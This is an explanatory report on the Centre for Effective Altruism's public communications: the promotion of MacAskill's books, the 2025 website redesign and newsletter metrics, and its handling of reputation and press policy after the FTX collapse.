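# How the Centre for Effective Altruism Communicates with the Public

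## CEA and the two books that introduced its ideas to the public

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and acts on them. It took shape about 15 years ago. Its followers, many of them young graduates in the United States and Britain, work on broad problems they call cause areas, mainly global health and poverty, animal welfare, and AI safety (work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems). Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) write in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that EA organisations usually choose between cause areas by asking how important and tractable a problem is, and how far other donors neglect it. AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but global health has for many years received much more money, according to Zachary Robinson, who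 heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that supports the effective altruism (EA) movement without directing it. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill co-founded it. CEA runs conferences, supports hundreds of local groups, makes grants through EA Funds, and works with journalists and with people in the movement who explain EA to outsiders.

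For most of its history CEA has operated inside a legal parent, Effective Ventures (EV). EV is the name of two charities, one British and one American, that give projects a legal home and administrative support, according to Effective Ventures' *EV's Structure and Charitable Status*. The British charity was itself called "Centre for Effective Altruism" until it was renamed, a change that Giving What We Can's *Announcement* (2022) made public that September. In November 2023 EV's trustees decided to turn all their projects into independent organisations, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025). CEA was the last to remain, and its progress report on 2025, *Building sustainable momentum*, set a target of leaving in early to mid-2026.

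That separation has probably happened, though the evidence is indirect. In April 2026 the legal notice on CEA's website still described it as an Effective Ventures project, as did a biography on the Effective Ventures site in August. But CEA's *Meet the team* page, which includes staff who joined in June 2026, lists CEA's own board and describes work on the spin-out as a staff member's previous job.

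CEA reaches the public through these channels:

- effectivealtruism.org, the website for newcomers, which holds an introduction to EA and a board of jobs, fellowships, courses and volunteering
- the EA Newsletter, a monthly email of news, podcasts, videos and opportunities for people who want to keep up with the movement
- the EA Forum, a discussion site that CEA builds and moderates, mostly for people already involved
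- social media accounts, which CEA uses to make more people aware of EA
- a media desk, which answers journalists and advises people whom journalists approach

Apart from the media desk, these are owned media, channels that an organisation controls itself. With a book, by contrast, the author and publisher control the text, and reviewers and interviewers then decide much of what the wider public hears about it. But a book has room for a full argument, and its publication gives newspapers and podcasts a reason to cover ideas that are not otherwise news.

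### *Doing Good Better* (2015)

The movement has relied on popular books from early on. Besides MacAskill's two, Taillandier and colleagues list Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) as the books that developed its main principle for general readers. Some of these books also had financial ties to the charities. In July 2023, EV's British accounts included a £77,911 fund for royalties and other income connected with *The Precipice*.

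*Doing Good Better* argues that good intentions are a poor guide to results, because some charities and careers do many times more good than others. It advises people who want to help to compare their options by asking how many people benefit and by how much, whether the problem is neglected, and what would have happened anyway. MacAskill opens with the PlayPump, a children's roundabout meant to pump water in African villages. It won celebrity backing but served many villages worse than an ordinary hand pump.

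He wrote for people who already gave to charity, or who were choosing a career and wanted it to do some good. They could follow and accept the argument without a background in philosophy or unusual beliefs. The book barely mentions AI risk. It introduces global catastrophic risks towards the end, as one group of candidate causes alongside poverty, factory farming and climate change, and most of its main examples come from global health.

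Much of the book's persuasive force came from its worked numbers, but they also dated it. One of the charities it recommended was the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats people for parasitic worms. EA researchers had already had trouble with deworming. Taillandier and colleagues recount how Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, had to revise its 2009 estimate of the treatment's cost-effectiveness after errors were found in the underlying figures. By 2022 GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, no longer included the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative among its top-rated charities. A website can be updated quickly, but printed copies of the book still carry the old recommendation. The title lasted better than the recommendations, and CEA's home page still promises "doing good better", although the phrase has since done poorly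 in testing.

### *What We Owe the Future* and CEA's preparations

MacAskill's second book for general readers, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), makes the case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He argues that future people matter morally as much as people alive today, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that what people do now can make their lives better or worse. He concludes that the present generation should do far more to prevent extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and to keep bad values from becoming permanent.

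*What We Owe the Future* gives AI much more prominence than *Doing Good Better* does, though it also covers engineered pandemics, war between great powers and technological stagnation. It discusses AI mainly in connection with what MacAskill calls value lock-in. Whoever controls a sufficiently advanced AI system, or the system itself if nobody controls it, might be able to fix one set of values in place for a very long time.

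MacAskill again wrote for general readers, but asked them to accept more. Someone can agree that bed nets are a good use of money without a theory of what we owe people who do not yet exist. Longtermism depends on such a theory, and philosophers disagree about it, including over whether adding happy people to the world is good in itself. It also depends on estimates that nobody can check. One EA donor told Taillandier and colleagues that the big expected-value figures behind longtermist giving were "kind of like magic numbers", and continued to give mostly to a malaria charity.

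After years of mostly avoiding the press, CEA had to decide how to handle the attention that such a book would bring. Julia Wise, a CEA staff member, set out the new approach in May 2022 in *EA will likely get more attention soon* (Wise, 2022). She acknowledged that most EA organisations had for several years done little or nothing to seek coverage, and that CEA's advice on talking to journalists was "mostly cautionary". She thought there had been good reasons for this, because dealing with the media is worthwhile only for those who do it well, and few EA projects had it as a priority. But although the choice made sense for each organisation, it had left the movement with few public explanations of itself.

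Several commenters on Wise's post thought the damage was worse than she allowed. One argued that if supporters refuse to talk, reporters talk to detractors, and the coverage is less accurate than an imperfect interview would have made it. Another reported that the top three Google results for "longtermism" in Germany were all very negative, two of them from the major news publications *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel*. A journalist added that silence did not keep the movement out of sight, because so much quotable EA material was already public. A hurried reporter's difficulty was finding a way through it, so the journalist suggested that people in EA act as guides to the material instead of gatekeepers. This comment seems the most useful, since it explains how a movement that published so much could still be so widely misunderstood.

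Wise's advice remained cautious. She asked people to read CEA's guide before answering a journalist and to report significant coverage to a central address. CEA's advisers had warned that denying a claim repeats it, so CEA would generally publish its own account of an issue rather than rebut misconceptions one by one. She suggested that individuals who disagreed with a criticism consider not replying. Wise was also asking EA projects for recent successes that reporters might want to cover. Staff from several organisations were working with a communications firm to determine which audiences mattered most and what they currently thought of EA.

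### The press campaign of summer 2022

*Some updates in EA communications*, posted on the EA Forum on 2 August 2022, two weeks before the book's American release, is the fullest contemporary account of the arrangements. Staff from four organisations had been meeting regularly: CEA; the Forethought Foundation, MacAskill's own research group; Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA work; and TSD, a strategic communications firm that had worked with Open Philanthropy for several years. They answered news inquiries, prepared spokespeople for interviews and drafted possible responses to articles, and had also drafted a longer-term strategy.

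The campaign was therefore a joint effort, with MacAskill as its public face. Basic Books published *What We Owe the Future* in the United States on 16 August, and Oneworld published it in Britain on 1 September. MacAskill did what the update calls an extensive podcast tour, as well as interviews and articles for high-profile newspapers, many of them timed for the fortnight before the American release. The organisers hoped to fill a gap in "accurate, public-facing descriptions of longtermism".

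Who paid for the launch is less clear. The update gives no budget or breakdown of costs among the publishers, Forethought, CEA and Open Philanthropy. "The author's team" and "CEA" were not clearly separate, because Forethought and CEA were both projects of the charity that became EV. Effective Ventures' later accounts describe part of Forethought's purpose as presenting effective altruism and longtermism "in social and traditional media", so promoting these ideas was part of the project's charitable work and not a private venture of MacAskill's. The accounts also show that EV's British charity got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy in the year to June 2025. If that was also true in 2022, Open Philanthropy would have funded much of what CEA and Forethought spent on the launch, but this is an inference and does not show how much they spent.

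The coverage came roughly on schedule. In the first half of August, the *New Yorker* published a long profile of MacAskill by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, *Time* put him on its cover, and the *New York Times* ran his essay "The Case for Longtermism", adapted from the book. He also appeared on the newspaper's podcast with Ezra Klein. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter, calling it a close match for his own philosophy. On the day of the American release, Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel on YouTube, published a video on whether civilisation is close to collapse, one of the book's main subjects. The book later reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, which reflects strong sales in a given week but doesn't measure total sales or readership.

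CEA used the same weeks to improve what curious people would find when they looked EA up. The August update introduced a new essay explaining effective altruism, which featured both global health and longtermist causes prominently. CEA also meant it to supply talking points for anyone speaking about EA in public, and asked Forum readers to criticise it before sharing it widely. The draft compared about 260,000 deaths from terrorism since 2011 with more than 20 million from COVID-19 to show that pandemics deserved more attention. One reader pointed out that the same comparison made in 2019 would have shown no COVID deaths. The reader argued that a decade of averages can mislead in either direction when rare disasters dominate a risk, and that engineered pandemics have no record to average. One of the people working on the essay proposed counting terrorism deaths from 1970 and including HIV/AIDS.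 Another reader objected that the passage on AI used the word "longtermism" without explaining it. CEA announced the essay on 23 August, a week after the book came out in the United States.

The essay described a movement that distributed malaria nets and also worried about the distant future, while the August coverage of the press tour focused on one philosopher and one new, contested idea. The organisers promoted longtermism because good public explanations of it were scarce. The choice was reasonable on those terms, but it meant that most newcomers heard first about the least widely shared part of EA.

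CEA offered to help others in the movement who might face reporters that summer. Anyone who received an interview request could write to its media address to ask whether to accept, and get media training if they did. The same staff would also advise on how to frame a blog post or whether to seek coverage for an announcement.

It also created the post of head of communications and hired Shakeel Hashim, then a news editor at *The Economist*, to fill it. Nobody had explicitly managed EA's communications before, though everyone in EA had wanted them to go well. According to the update, Hashim would work on communications for the movement as a whole, in coordination with partner organisations, and would not focus on promoting CEA. He would seek coverage in credible outlets, build relationships with spokespeople and advise them on when to talk to journalists. This was an ambitious brief because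 the movement had no leader and Hashim, as an employee of one charity, could advise the other organisations but had no authority over them. The timing was also awkward, since he started in early September, after the book had come out on both sides of the Atlantic and the largest pieces had run.

### Whether books bring people in

Individual cases are easy to find. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) recalls reading *Doing Good Better* and, some months later, flying from a diplomatic posting in west Africa to California for the movement's 2017 conference. Few adverts or social media posts could have had that effect on someone so far from any EA group. But people who write about EA years later are the ones the book won over, so we can't tell from their stories how common the experience is.

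More systematic evidence comes from the EA Survey, in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities asks people in the movement where they first heard of EA. In the 2020 and 2022 rounds, personal contacts and 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, were among the most common answers. Books bring some people in, but the survey groups them with articles and blog posts, so the headline results are of limited use for judging any single title.

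The larger difficulty is that the survey reaches only people who joined. It can show what share of members came through books, but CEA would need to know what share of readers became members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people read a book and 200 of them join, while a university group talks to 1,000 students and 200 of those join. The book and the group would account for equal numbers of members in the survey, even though a student who talked to the group was a hundred times more likely to join than someone who read the book. The book could still be the better investment, depending on what each cost, which the survey doesn't measure either.

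The survey also can't count readers whom a book put off, or journalists and civil servants who came away with a better opinion of EA but never joined anything. These people matter a good deal for *What We Owe the Future*, because the organisers wanted the public to understand longtermism as well as to recruit. The respondents are also unusual, so what worked on them may not work on most readers of a bestseller. Taillandier and colleagues, using survey data from 2019, report that more than 90 per cent had a higher-education degree, 46 per cent were vegan, and a fifth had attended one of the world's top 20 universities.

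The wording of the question also matters. A student might hear of EA from a friend, think little of it, and commit only after reading *Doing Good Better* a year later. Asked about first contact, the student would name the friend. Such a question probably understates the influence of books, since people more often read a whole book as a second step than as a first. A fairer test would follow new readers and similar non-readers over several years and compare how many of each went on to donate, change jobs or join a group.

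Nobody had time to run such a test on the 2022 campaign before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. At the start of the month, *What We Owe the Future* had been on sale for eleven weeks in the United States and nine in Britain, and Hashim had been in his post for about two months. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous donor. CEA later retreated from press campaigns of this kind.

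## The website and the newsletter

Someone who has read one of MacAskill's books, or seen EA in the news and wants to know what it is, will probably end up at effectivealtruism.org. CEA has arranged the site so that visitors can go from a quick look at the landing page to subscribing to the newsletter, joining a course or applying to a conference.

### From the landing page to a subscription

CEA asks very little of visitors to the landing page, *Find the best ways to help others*, who spent about a minute there on average in 2025. That is enough time to read a short definition of EA, start a video about someone who applies it, and see a few results, such as the more than 11,000 people who have pledged to give away a tenth of their income. Further down, the page has a newsletter sign-up box and a link to other ways of taking part.

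The introductory essay, now titled *Effective altruism in depth*, takes about 12 minutes to read. It covers five problems: pandemics, the lack of basic medicine in poor countries, AI alignment, factory farming and poor decision-making by institutions. For each, it explains why people in EA chose the problem and then what they have done about it. The essay also relies on some unfamiliar comparisons. For example, governments in Britain and the United States will typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500. Four principles follow: scope sensitivity (recognising that some actions do far more good than others), impartiality, a "scout mindset" (trying to see the world accurately and being willing to change one's mind) and recognition of tradeoffs.

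CEA has revised the essay since it appeared in August 2022, with Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours as a main author. It has addressed Forum readers' main complaints about the draft. The current text counts deaths from terrorism over 50 years, compares them with deaths from HIV/AIDS as well as COVID-19, and defines longtermism at its first use. The public request for criticism seems to have improved the essay.

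CEA changed the principles with much less discussion. The 2022 essay listed prioritisation, impartial altruism, open truthseeking and a collaborative spirit. Some time after the 2025 redesign, a community builder noticed that CEA had replaced them without telling anyone. He contrasted this with 2017, when CEA had invited other organisations to endorse an earlier list, and he thought the new principles contained more jargon. Agnes Hasselblad, the CEA designer responsible for the site, said the change was meant to match the four principles that CEA already treated as the core of EA. CEA had dropped the reference to collaboration by mistake, and Hasselblad restored it as a paragraph below the list.

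At the end of the essay, and again on the *Take action* page, CEA asks visitors for a larger commitment. They can join a small group for a free eight-week online course or apply to a conference. The site's menu, which also appears on *Resources*, links to the board of jobs and fellowships and to EA Funds, where they can donate. Subscribing to the newsletter takes the least effort, since it requires only an email address. CEA offers it at every stage, next to a running count of how many people have subscribed that day.

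New subscribers also get a free book from a choice of six, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's current sign-up page, *The Effective Altruism Newsletter*. Three are by Peter Singer, and the others are *The Precipice*, *80,000 Hours* and *Doing Good Better*, so CEA is still giving away a book with an outdated charity recommendation. *What We Owe the Future*, the subject of the 2022 press campaign, is not on the list.

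### The redesign of May 2025

Hasselblad, then named Agnes Stenlund, led the redesign that produced most of this route. It had three goals. Visitors should find EA easier to understand, think better of it, and be more likely to do something useful next, such as subscribing, exploring a career or donating. CEA had three audiences in mind:

- young people and professionals who might take up a high-impact career
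- journalists, policymakers and senior professionals who shape opinion or hold power
- donors, from individuals to large foundations

Hasselblad replaced the old landing page's graph of economic growth with a short video of EA projects. The new page also featured more real people and organisations, and answers to common questions. In user tests, people had clicked around the old menu without finding what they wanted, so Hasselblad shortened it and replaced vague labels such as "About" and "Connect" with concrete ones such as "conferences" and "courses". The site also got a "Take action" page. Until then, visitors who wanted to do something had to follow a link to the EA Forum.

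To improve EA's image, CEA first had to decide what it wanted people to associate with EA. A working group settled on words such as "compassionate", "competent" and "action-oriented". It drew on outside research, a stakeholder survey with 28 responses, and a 2023 survey by the communications firm And-Now of 689 newsletter subscribers, 26 CEA staff and 16 external stakeholders. Because external stakeholders made up only about 2 per cent of And-Now's respondents, its survey is good evidence of how EA looks to people who already read CEA's emails, but very weak evidence of how it looks to a journalist or a policymaker. Hasselblad's surveys and interviews on the old site, some of them with people who knew little about EA, were probably a better guide to how newcomers see it.

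Rethink Priorities tested wording for the new site. CEA chose the tagline "Find the best ways to help others" based on the results. The old site's slogan, "Doing good better", came last. Describing EA as a "philosophy" and a "movement" also tested better than calling it a "research field" and a "practical community".

CEA gave no scores or sample size when it announced these results, and it doesn't seem to have published them since. It is therefore unclear how badly "Doing good better" lost, or whether participants were judging clarity, appeal or something else. One commenter asked whether CEA would publish its research on the brand, and another could point only to separate Rethink Priorities studies of how to frame EA and longtermism. Hasselblad planned a follow-up post once there were more data on the redesign. It doesn't seem to have appeared, although CEA's reports on 2025 include a few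 of the numbers.

CEA has not applied the findings consistently. Soon after the redesign, *Find the best ways to help others* described EA as "a philosophy" and "a movement". The current version describes it as "both an ongoing research project and a global movement". In the introductory essay, once titled *What is effective altruism?*, "practical community" has become "practical movement" but "research field" has stayed. The essay's first sentence used to be about finding the best ways "to help others", which did well in testing, but is now about finding the best ways "to do good". CEA has not explained the difference, though a phrase that works as a tagline may not suit an essay.

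Some national groups would have liked earlier notice. EA Belgium was using "Doing good better" on its website when CEA announced that the phrase had come last. A community builder at EA Netherlands wrote that his group had spent time and money on a new website and visual identity without knowing what CEA was planning. A member of CEA's communications staff replied that CEA had surveyed community builders for the brand research, and that until March 2025 she had been its only full-time communications employee.

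### The newsletter

Volunteers built the newsletter's readership. Evan Gaensbauer announced it on the EA Forum in March 2015, according to the Forum's topic page, *Effective Altruism Newsletter*. Pascal Zimmer, a volunteer who had helped start it, led the team for three years and sent most of the issues, with support at various times from Rethink Charity and the EA Hub, a community website. Issues came out roughly every two weeks in late 2015 and monthly from January 2016. The December 2018 issue, in the Centre for Effective Altruism's archive *The EA Newsletter*, includes a message thanking Zimmer for bringing the list to 50,000 subscribers.

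CEA now runs the newsletter with its own staff, though it is not clear exactly when it took over. The list shrank in 2023 and 2024, recovered in 2025, and had almost 64,000 subscribers in February 2026. The volunteers had built it to 50,000 in less than four years, and it has gained a net 14,000 in the seven years since. The total overstates readership, because many subscribers never open the emails. CEA prefers to count those who click on at least one link during the year, and in 2025 there were 14,535, somewhat less than a quarter of the list.

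Toby Tremlett was posting issues of the newsletter on the Forum by September 2024, and the April 2026 issue is signed "Toby". Staff go through hundreds of articles, reports and podcasts each month and pick a few to summarise, then add jobs, courses and events. They have had to cut material to keep the email readable. The newsletter used to include news from EA organisations, but it "got far too long", according to *EA Organization Updates thread February 2026* (2026), so this news moved to the Forum, where it has not attracted much attention.

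In the April 2026 issue, for example, Toby opens with three favourite links and some application deadlines, then discusses each link at more length.

The first is about Anthropic's decision not to release its new AI model, Mythos, to the public. Subscribers learn that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in a widely used operating system, and that Anthropic was giving selected companies access so that they could secure their software first. Toby advises taking the news "with a pinch of salt", because it makes Anthropic look responsible and powerful, and because a company's internal tests usually make a model look more impressive than outside tests do.

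The second item is about farmed fish. Animal welfare groups had persuaded large producers to stun fish before slaughter, but a review by Rethink Priorities found no good evidence that the method makes seabream and seabass insensible. A fish that has stopped moving may only be paralysed. An editor's note added later that month explains that Rethink Priorities wants better evidence and was not challenging the producers' commitments. It was evidently worried that people would read the review as an attack on the campaign.

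The third is about *In Development*, a new magazine on global development. Its first article, by GiveDirectly co-founder Paul Niehaus, describes how the charity has given more than $1 billion in cash to over 2 million people in extreme poverty. Toby's summary highlights a trial that GiveDirectly ran to answer donors' worries about inflation. The trial produced the first experimental estimate of how much large cash transfers add to the surrounding economy.

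The rest of the email mostly lists opportunities. A short section of other news comes first, then three job boards and selected vacancies, including a research post at Giving What We Can and a co-director's job at EA Netherlands. The email then lists conferences in Washington and London, a paid residency in AI safety, CEA's own career-change bootcamps, and funding and prizes. It ends with a "timeless classic" (a 2021 podcast interview about the case for giving people cash) and a request to fill in an impact survey.

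Toby does quite a lot in this issue to make readers more sceptical. The first item includes a warning about a company's good publicity, and the second reports weak evidence behind a campaign many subscribers probably supported. It is only one issue, but it reads more like a digest for people who want to follow the subject than an advertisement for EA.

### What the 2025 figures measure

CEA reported large improvements in how visitors and subscribers responded in 2025. CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar (2026), give the two percentages in this table, and its growth team published the counts.

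| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors who subscribe | 0.6% | 2.6% | 4.3 times the old rate |
| Click rate on onboarding emails | 10.6% | 17.5% | up 65% |
| Visitors who view three or more pages | 31,000 | 40,208 | up 30% |
| Subscribers who click at least one link in the year | 12,354 | 14,535 | up 18% |

The first row shows the conversion rate, here the share of visitors who subscribe. Of every 10,000 visitors, 60 used to subscribe and 260 do now. Zach and Oscar describe this as an increase "by 3.3x", which is correct because the 200 extra subscribers are about 3.3 times the original 60, but readers may not realize that the new rate is about 4.3 times the old one.

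An improvement this big is unlikely to be chance, and the new site is the obvious explanation, but CEA published no control group for any of these figures. They compare one period with another, and several things may have changed in between. CEA may have made the newsletter box more prominent or promoted the free book more heavily. The mix of visitors may also have shifted, since people who arrive from a podcast about EA are more likely to subscribe than people who clicked on a search result by accident. When the site launched, Hasselblad was planning A/B tests, in which each visitor sees one of two versions at random. Such tests could separate the effect of a design change from that of different visitors, but CEA does not seem to have published any results.

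The increase in clicks on the onboarding emails, which people receive after subscribing, has a similar problem. Zach and Oscar attribute it to CEA's improvements to the emails, but the first email contains the link for claiming the free book. If more people joined for the book, more of them would click, whether or not anything else in the email interested them.

The page-view figure is a count, not a rate, so it would have risen by 30 per cent if traffic had grown by 30 per cent and visitors had behaved as before. The redesign may also have raised the count without making visitors more engaged. Someone who went from the landing page to the essay and then looked for something to do used to leave for the Forum after two pages. The same person now views a third page on the same site, which CEA counts as greater engagement.

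None of this shows whether subscribers go on to donate or change careers. CEA treats a click in the newsletter as weak evidence. In its engagement funnel, CEA sorts people into stages from first contact to deep involvement, and it puts newsletter clicks in the same early stage as viewing three web pages. It describes people at this stage as curious and says their action may be a one-off. The newsletter's impact survey doesn't help much, because it is addressed to readers who have already taken action. Rory Fenton, who joined CEA in January 2026 to lead its strategy and evaluation work, said in February that measuring its effect on careers and donations was a top priority.

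### The argument over the landing page

Most Forum comments on the redesign were warm. One person who works in communications was pleased that helping others was now "front and center", and thought the stories about individuals made EA seem more human. Harri Besceli, who worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021, mildly preferred the old page. To Besceli, the new one seemed more like the website of "a corporation that wants me to buy their product" and less like a place to get information. On a scale from 1 (Wikipedia) to 10 (Adidas), Besceli rated it about 5.5 and would have preferred a 3.5, or even a 3.

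Besceli's main example was a "Featured in" section with the logos of outlets such as the BBC and the *New York Times*. It seemed to imply that anyone who respected those institutions should respect EA too, and some of the outlets had published very unflattering pieces about the movement. Besceli thought people should join EA because of explicit arguments, and that a text-heavy page at least shows visitors that arguments matter there. Another commenter agreed about the logos, which seem to be gone from the current page. Besceli liked the new tagline and the early link to the essay, so Besceli was not objecting to plain language.

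Besceli returned to the subject in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026), which criticises CEA's wider strategy for growth and reputation. It repeats the charge that the site is meant to persuade more than to inform, and proposes that CEA give people a full picture of EA, "warts and all". A commenter who works in communications replied that this is pointless early on, because newcomers don't yet care about the movement's faults and want to know whether EA can help them have an impact. On this view, CEA needs a simple message and techniques such as showing that other people have already joined in order to be heard at all.

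The reply is convincing about simplicity, which Besceli had not really disputed. A visitor who stays for a minute can't absorb a history of the movement's mistakes. The reply is less convincing about what CEA can leave out, because the site is also meant for journalists and policymakers, many of whom will already know about FTX. The introductory essay rejects "ends justify the means" reasoning but does not mention FTX, even though readers spend 12 minutes on it. The sign-up rate can't settle the argument, because a more persuasive page would raise it even if visitors understood EA no better. Hasselblad's surveys and interviews could help, since they used the same tests of understanding for the old and new sites, but CEA has not published the results.

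## Repairing effective altruism's reputation after FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, raised money in early 2022 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026). He said he was getting rich to give the money away, and in April 2022 he explained his approach at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had once sat on the board of EV's American charity. EV trustee Nick Beckstead ran Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, which funded EV's projects, and MacAskill, another trustee, advised it. FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years in prison for defrauding customers of billions of dollars, as Roberts (2026) notes in *Obamas' Netflix drama 'The Altruists' turns Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud into a love story*. The movement lost money it had been counting on, but the damage to its reputation lasted longer. Many outsiders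 had seen Bankman-Fried as the main example of someone living by EA's ideas. They wondered whether those ideas had encouraged the fraud, and whether the people who had praised him should have known better.

### Silence, and then "EA as a university"

EV reacted by requiring staff and trustees, for the rest of 2022, to get central approval for any public statement about FTX, including EA Forum posts and podcast appearances. The rule applied to every EV project, including CEA. EV loosened the policy a little in late December. From February 2023, staff needed approval only to comment on EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX.

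Robinson, who became chief executive of EV's American charity in January 2023, later explained the reasons. EV's lawyers had repeatedly and strongly advised against public statements, because FTX's bankruptcy estate might make claims on the money EV had received and could use a careless sentence against EV. EV also needed time to establish basic facts, such as how much FTX money it held, because the money had come from several FTX entities and EV had already spent some of it. About a dozen projects shared EV's two charities, so a statement by CEA could create legal risk for projects that didn't want to discuss FTX.

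The policy had serious drawbacks. MacAskill tried several times to publish something about FTX, but EV's lawyers advised against letting him, so the movement's best-known spokesman said little when people most wanted to hear from him. Some staff stayed quiet even after EV relaxed the rules, because they were confused or scared. Hashim had announced the restriction on the Forum in November 2022, but EV didn't fully explain it until 2024. Two trustees had intended to write an explanation but resigned first, and Robinson then put it off.

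Robinson thinks the policy was too conservative. When EV pressed its lawyers for their reasoning, it often found their advice broader than it needed to be. He also thinks the policy reduced the community's trust in EA's leaders and institutions. But he remains very unsure whether adopting it was a mistake, since it may have prevented lawsuits. The risk of lawsuits seems to make the first few weeks of the policy easy to defend, but it is harder to defend going so long without explaining the policy more fully, because that would have carried much less legal risk than talking about FTX.

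Forum commenters had warned CEA before the collapse that reporters would talk to detractors if supporters kept quiet. CEA eventually agreed. In *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, Robinson and Howie (2025) wrote that by not defending itself the movement had "let critics define us and lost ground in public discourse". They blamed a long history of underinvesting in communications, of which the legal restriction was only the most extreme case.

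By mid-2023 CEA could talk about most subjects again, but Hashim decided against another press campaign like the one in summer 2022. Bankman-Fried's trial and several books were due in the autumn. Seeking coverage just before then would have reminded reporters of EA at a bad moment, and many of the articles would have been about FTX. CEA was also looking for a new chief executive, who might change its strategy or even its name, so it hadn't settled on how to describe EA. Hashim preferred to "assert on our own channels what EA is and stands for".

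Hashim loosely called the message he had in mind "EA as a university". CEA would present EA as a place for intellectual exploration, research, and real-world impact and innovation. It planned to improve its social media accounts, and was considering a blog and materials for group organisers. The university comparison suited EA's research better than its donors, and when a Forum reader asked where pledges to give fitted in, Hashim had no simple answer. He wanted effective giving to grow separately from EA and its "baggage", though he expected much of CEA's content to encourage donations. The team behind the plan was Hashim and one colleague, and Hashim was also busy with AI work that did not use the EA name.

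Before Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried came out that October, West told Forum users in *Ben West's Shortform* that CEA had improved its communications and legal processes and could respond faster to news. Some of the constraints still applied. West suggested that people who might find the coverage stressful plan ahead for it.

### Robinson's defence of EA in 2024

Robinson took over CEA in February 2024. That spring the *Washington Post* published his opinion article, "After Bankman-Fried, effective altruists won't be fooled again". He wrote that CEA and other EA organisations had responded to FTX's collapse with "reflection and institutional reform". As evidence, he cited an outside legal investigation, closer checks on donors, new conflict-of-interest policies, and changes to the board and staff.

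Forum readers mostly argued about the investigation. EV had hired the law firm Mintz, which interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at EV knew about the fraud. The investigation and related legal work cost more than $750,000. EV published little beyond the main conclusion, to protect confidences and legal privilege. One critic said the article "rings quite hollow", arguing that the investigation was meant to clear CEA's name and had hindered reflection by keeping MacAskill from publishing his own reflections. A former member of one of EV's boards agreed that the article was something of a puff piece, but argued that hiring outside investigators was a meaningful signal, because an organisation with something to hide would have had much more to lose by letting them in.

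A third commenter replied that the signal was weak when EV could choose what to publish afterwards. EV could have announced a list of questions in advance, including some about negligence, and promised to have the investigators answer each one. Readers could have drawn conclusions from any question EV left unanswered. This seems right. Informed people wanted to know whether the movement's leaders had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried, and the published finding doesn't address that. Few of them suspected that CEA's staff had helped to steal customers' money.

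Robinson was more candid on the Forum. In his 2024 account of the lessons from EV, he acknowledged that in 2022 some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. He said that both boards had been completely replaced since the collapse, and that EV now checked the background of anyone likely to donate more than $50,000. But he thought even these checks would probably have missed the fraud at FTX, because finding it would have taken at least an expert financial audit. Robinson was therefore less confident than the headline "Won't be fooled again" suggested, although newspapers usually write their own headlines.

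He also opposed a further, public investigation. He said that the people who knew most had legal and personal reasons not to cooperate, and that sceptics wouldn't trust an investigator from within EA. He doubted that an outsider would understand the community well enough to convince its members.

CEA aimed most of its communications that year at people already in the movement. At a conference in London, Robinson introduced "stewardship", CEA's word for taking more responsibility for the movement's direction, growth and reputation without claiming to own it. Robinson also visited more than half a dozen countries and held over 200 one-on-one meetings. CEA deliberately put off trying to grow the movement while it rebuilt its own staff and plans. It also made what Robinson called important mistakes in hiring for communications, and started 2025 with one full-time communications employee.

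### The stewardship strategy

In March 2025 CEA turned to the wider public. Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie wrote that EA had spent more than two years in a "defensive crouch", and they made improving the EA brand one of their main aims. By "brand", CEA means what outsiders know, believe and feel about effective altruism. They wanted a better brand to help attract recruits. They also wanted a more stable one, so that a bad news story would do less harm to fundraising and morale, and people working outside EA would not feel they had to hide their connection to it.

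CEA gave four brand goals the highest priority for 2025:

- improve what key outside audiences know and feel about EA
- build a network of spokespeople
- establish a strong presence on its own channels
- hire a communications team

It gave lower priority to the community's view of the brand, media relations, public debate about EA, and helping other EA organisations with their communications.

CEA wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three, after five people joined and three left. Zach and Oscar say that few candidates have the right skills and know EA well, and that other EA organisations compete for the same people. The brand also put some candidates off. CEA cut back its work with spokespeople because it had too few staff to coordinate them.

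CEA did more on its own channels. It redesigned the website and ran a campaign called EA Stories to make the movement seem more human, and its social media following grew by 15 per cent. Zach and Oscar prefer to count followers because following an account suggests lasting interest, whereas a like or a share may be a one-off. They don't say how many followers CEA started with or who the new ones are. If most were already in the movement, the increase is weak evidence about EA's reputation outside it.

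The clearest improvement was in the community's own morale, which CEA had treated as a lower priority. Members took part willingly in EA Stories, and more people wanted to work with CEA on communications than it could handle. One of CEA's most popular efforts was an April Fools' Day post on the Forum in 2025, a mock press release announcing that CEA would no longer identify as an effective altruism organisation but would go on doing exactly the same work, "just with better PR". The joke was about people and organisations that benefit from the movement but call themselves merely "EA-adjacent". A job candidate later told the post's author that she had been reluctant to have EA on her CV, felt embarrassed after reading the post, and applied.

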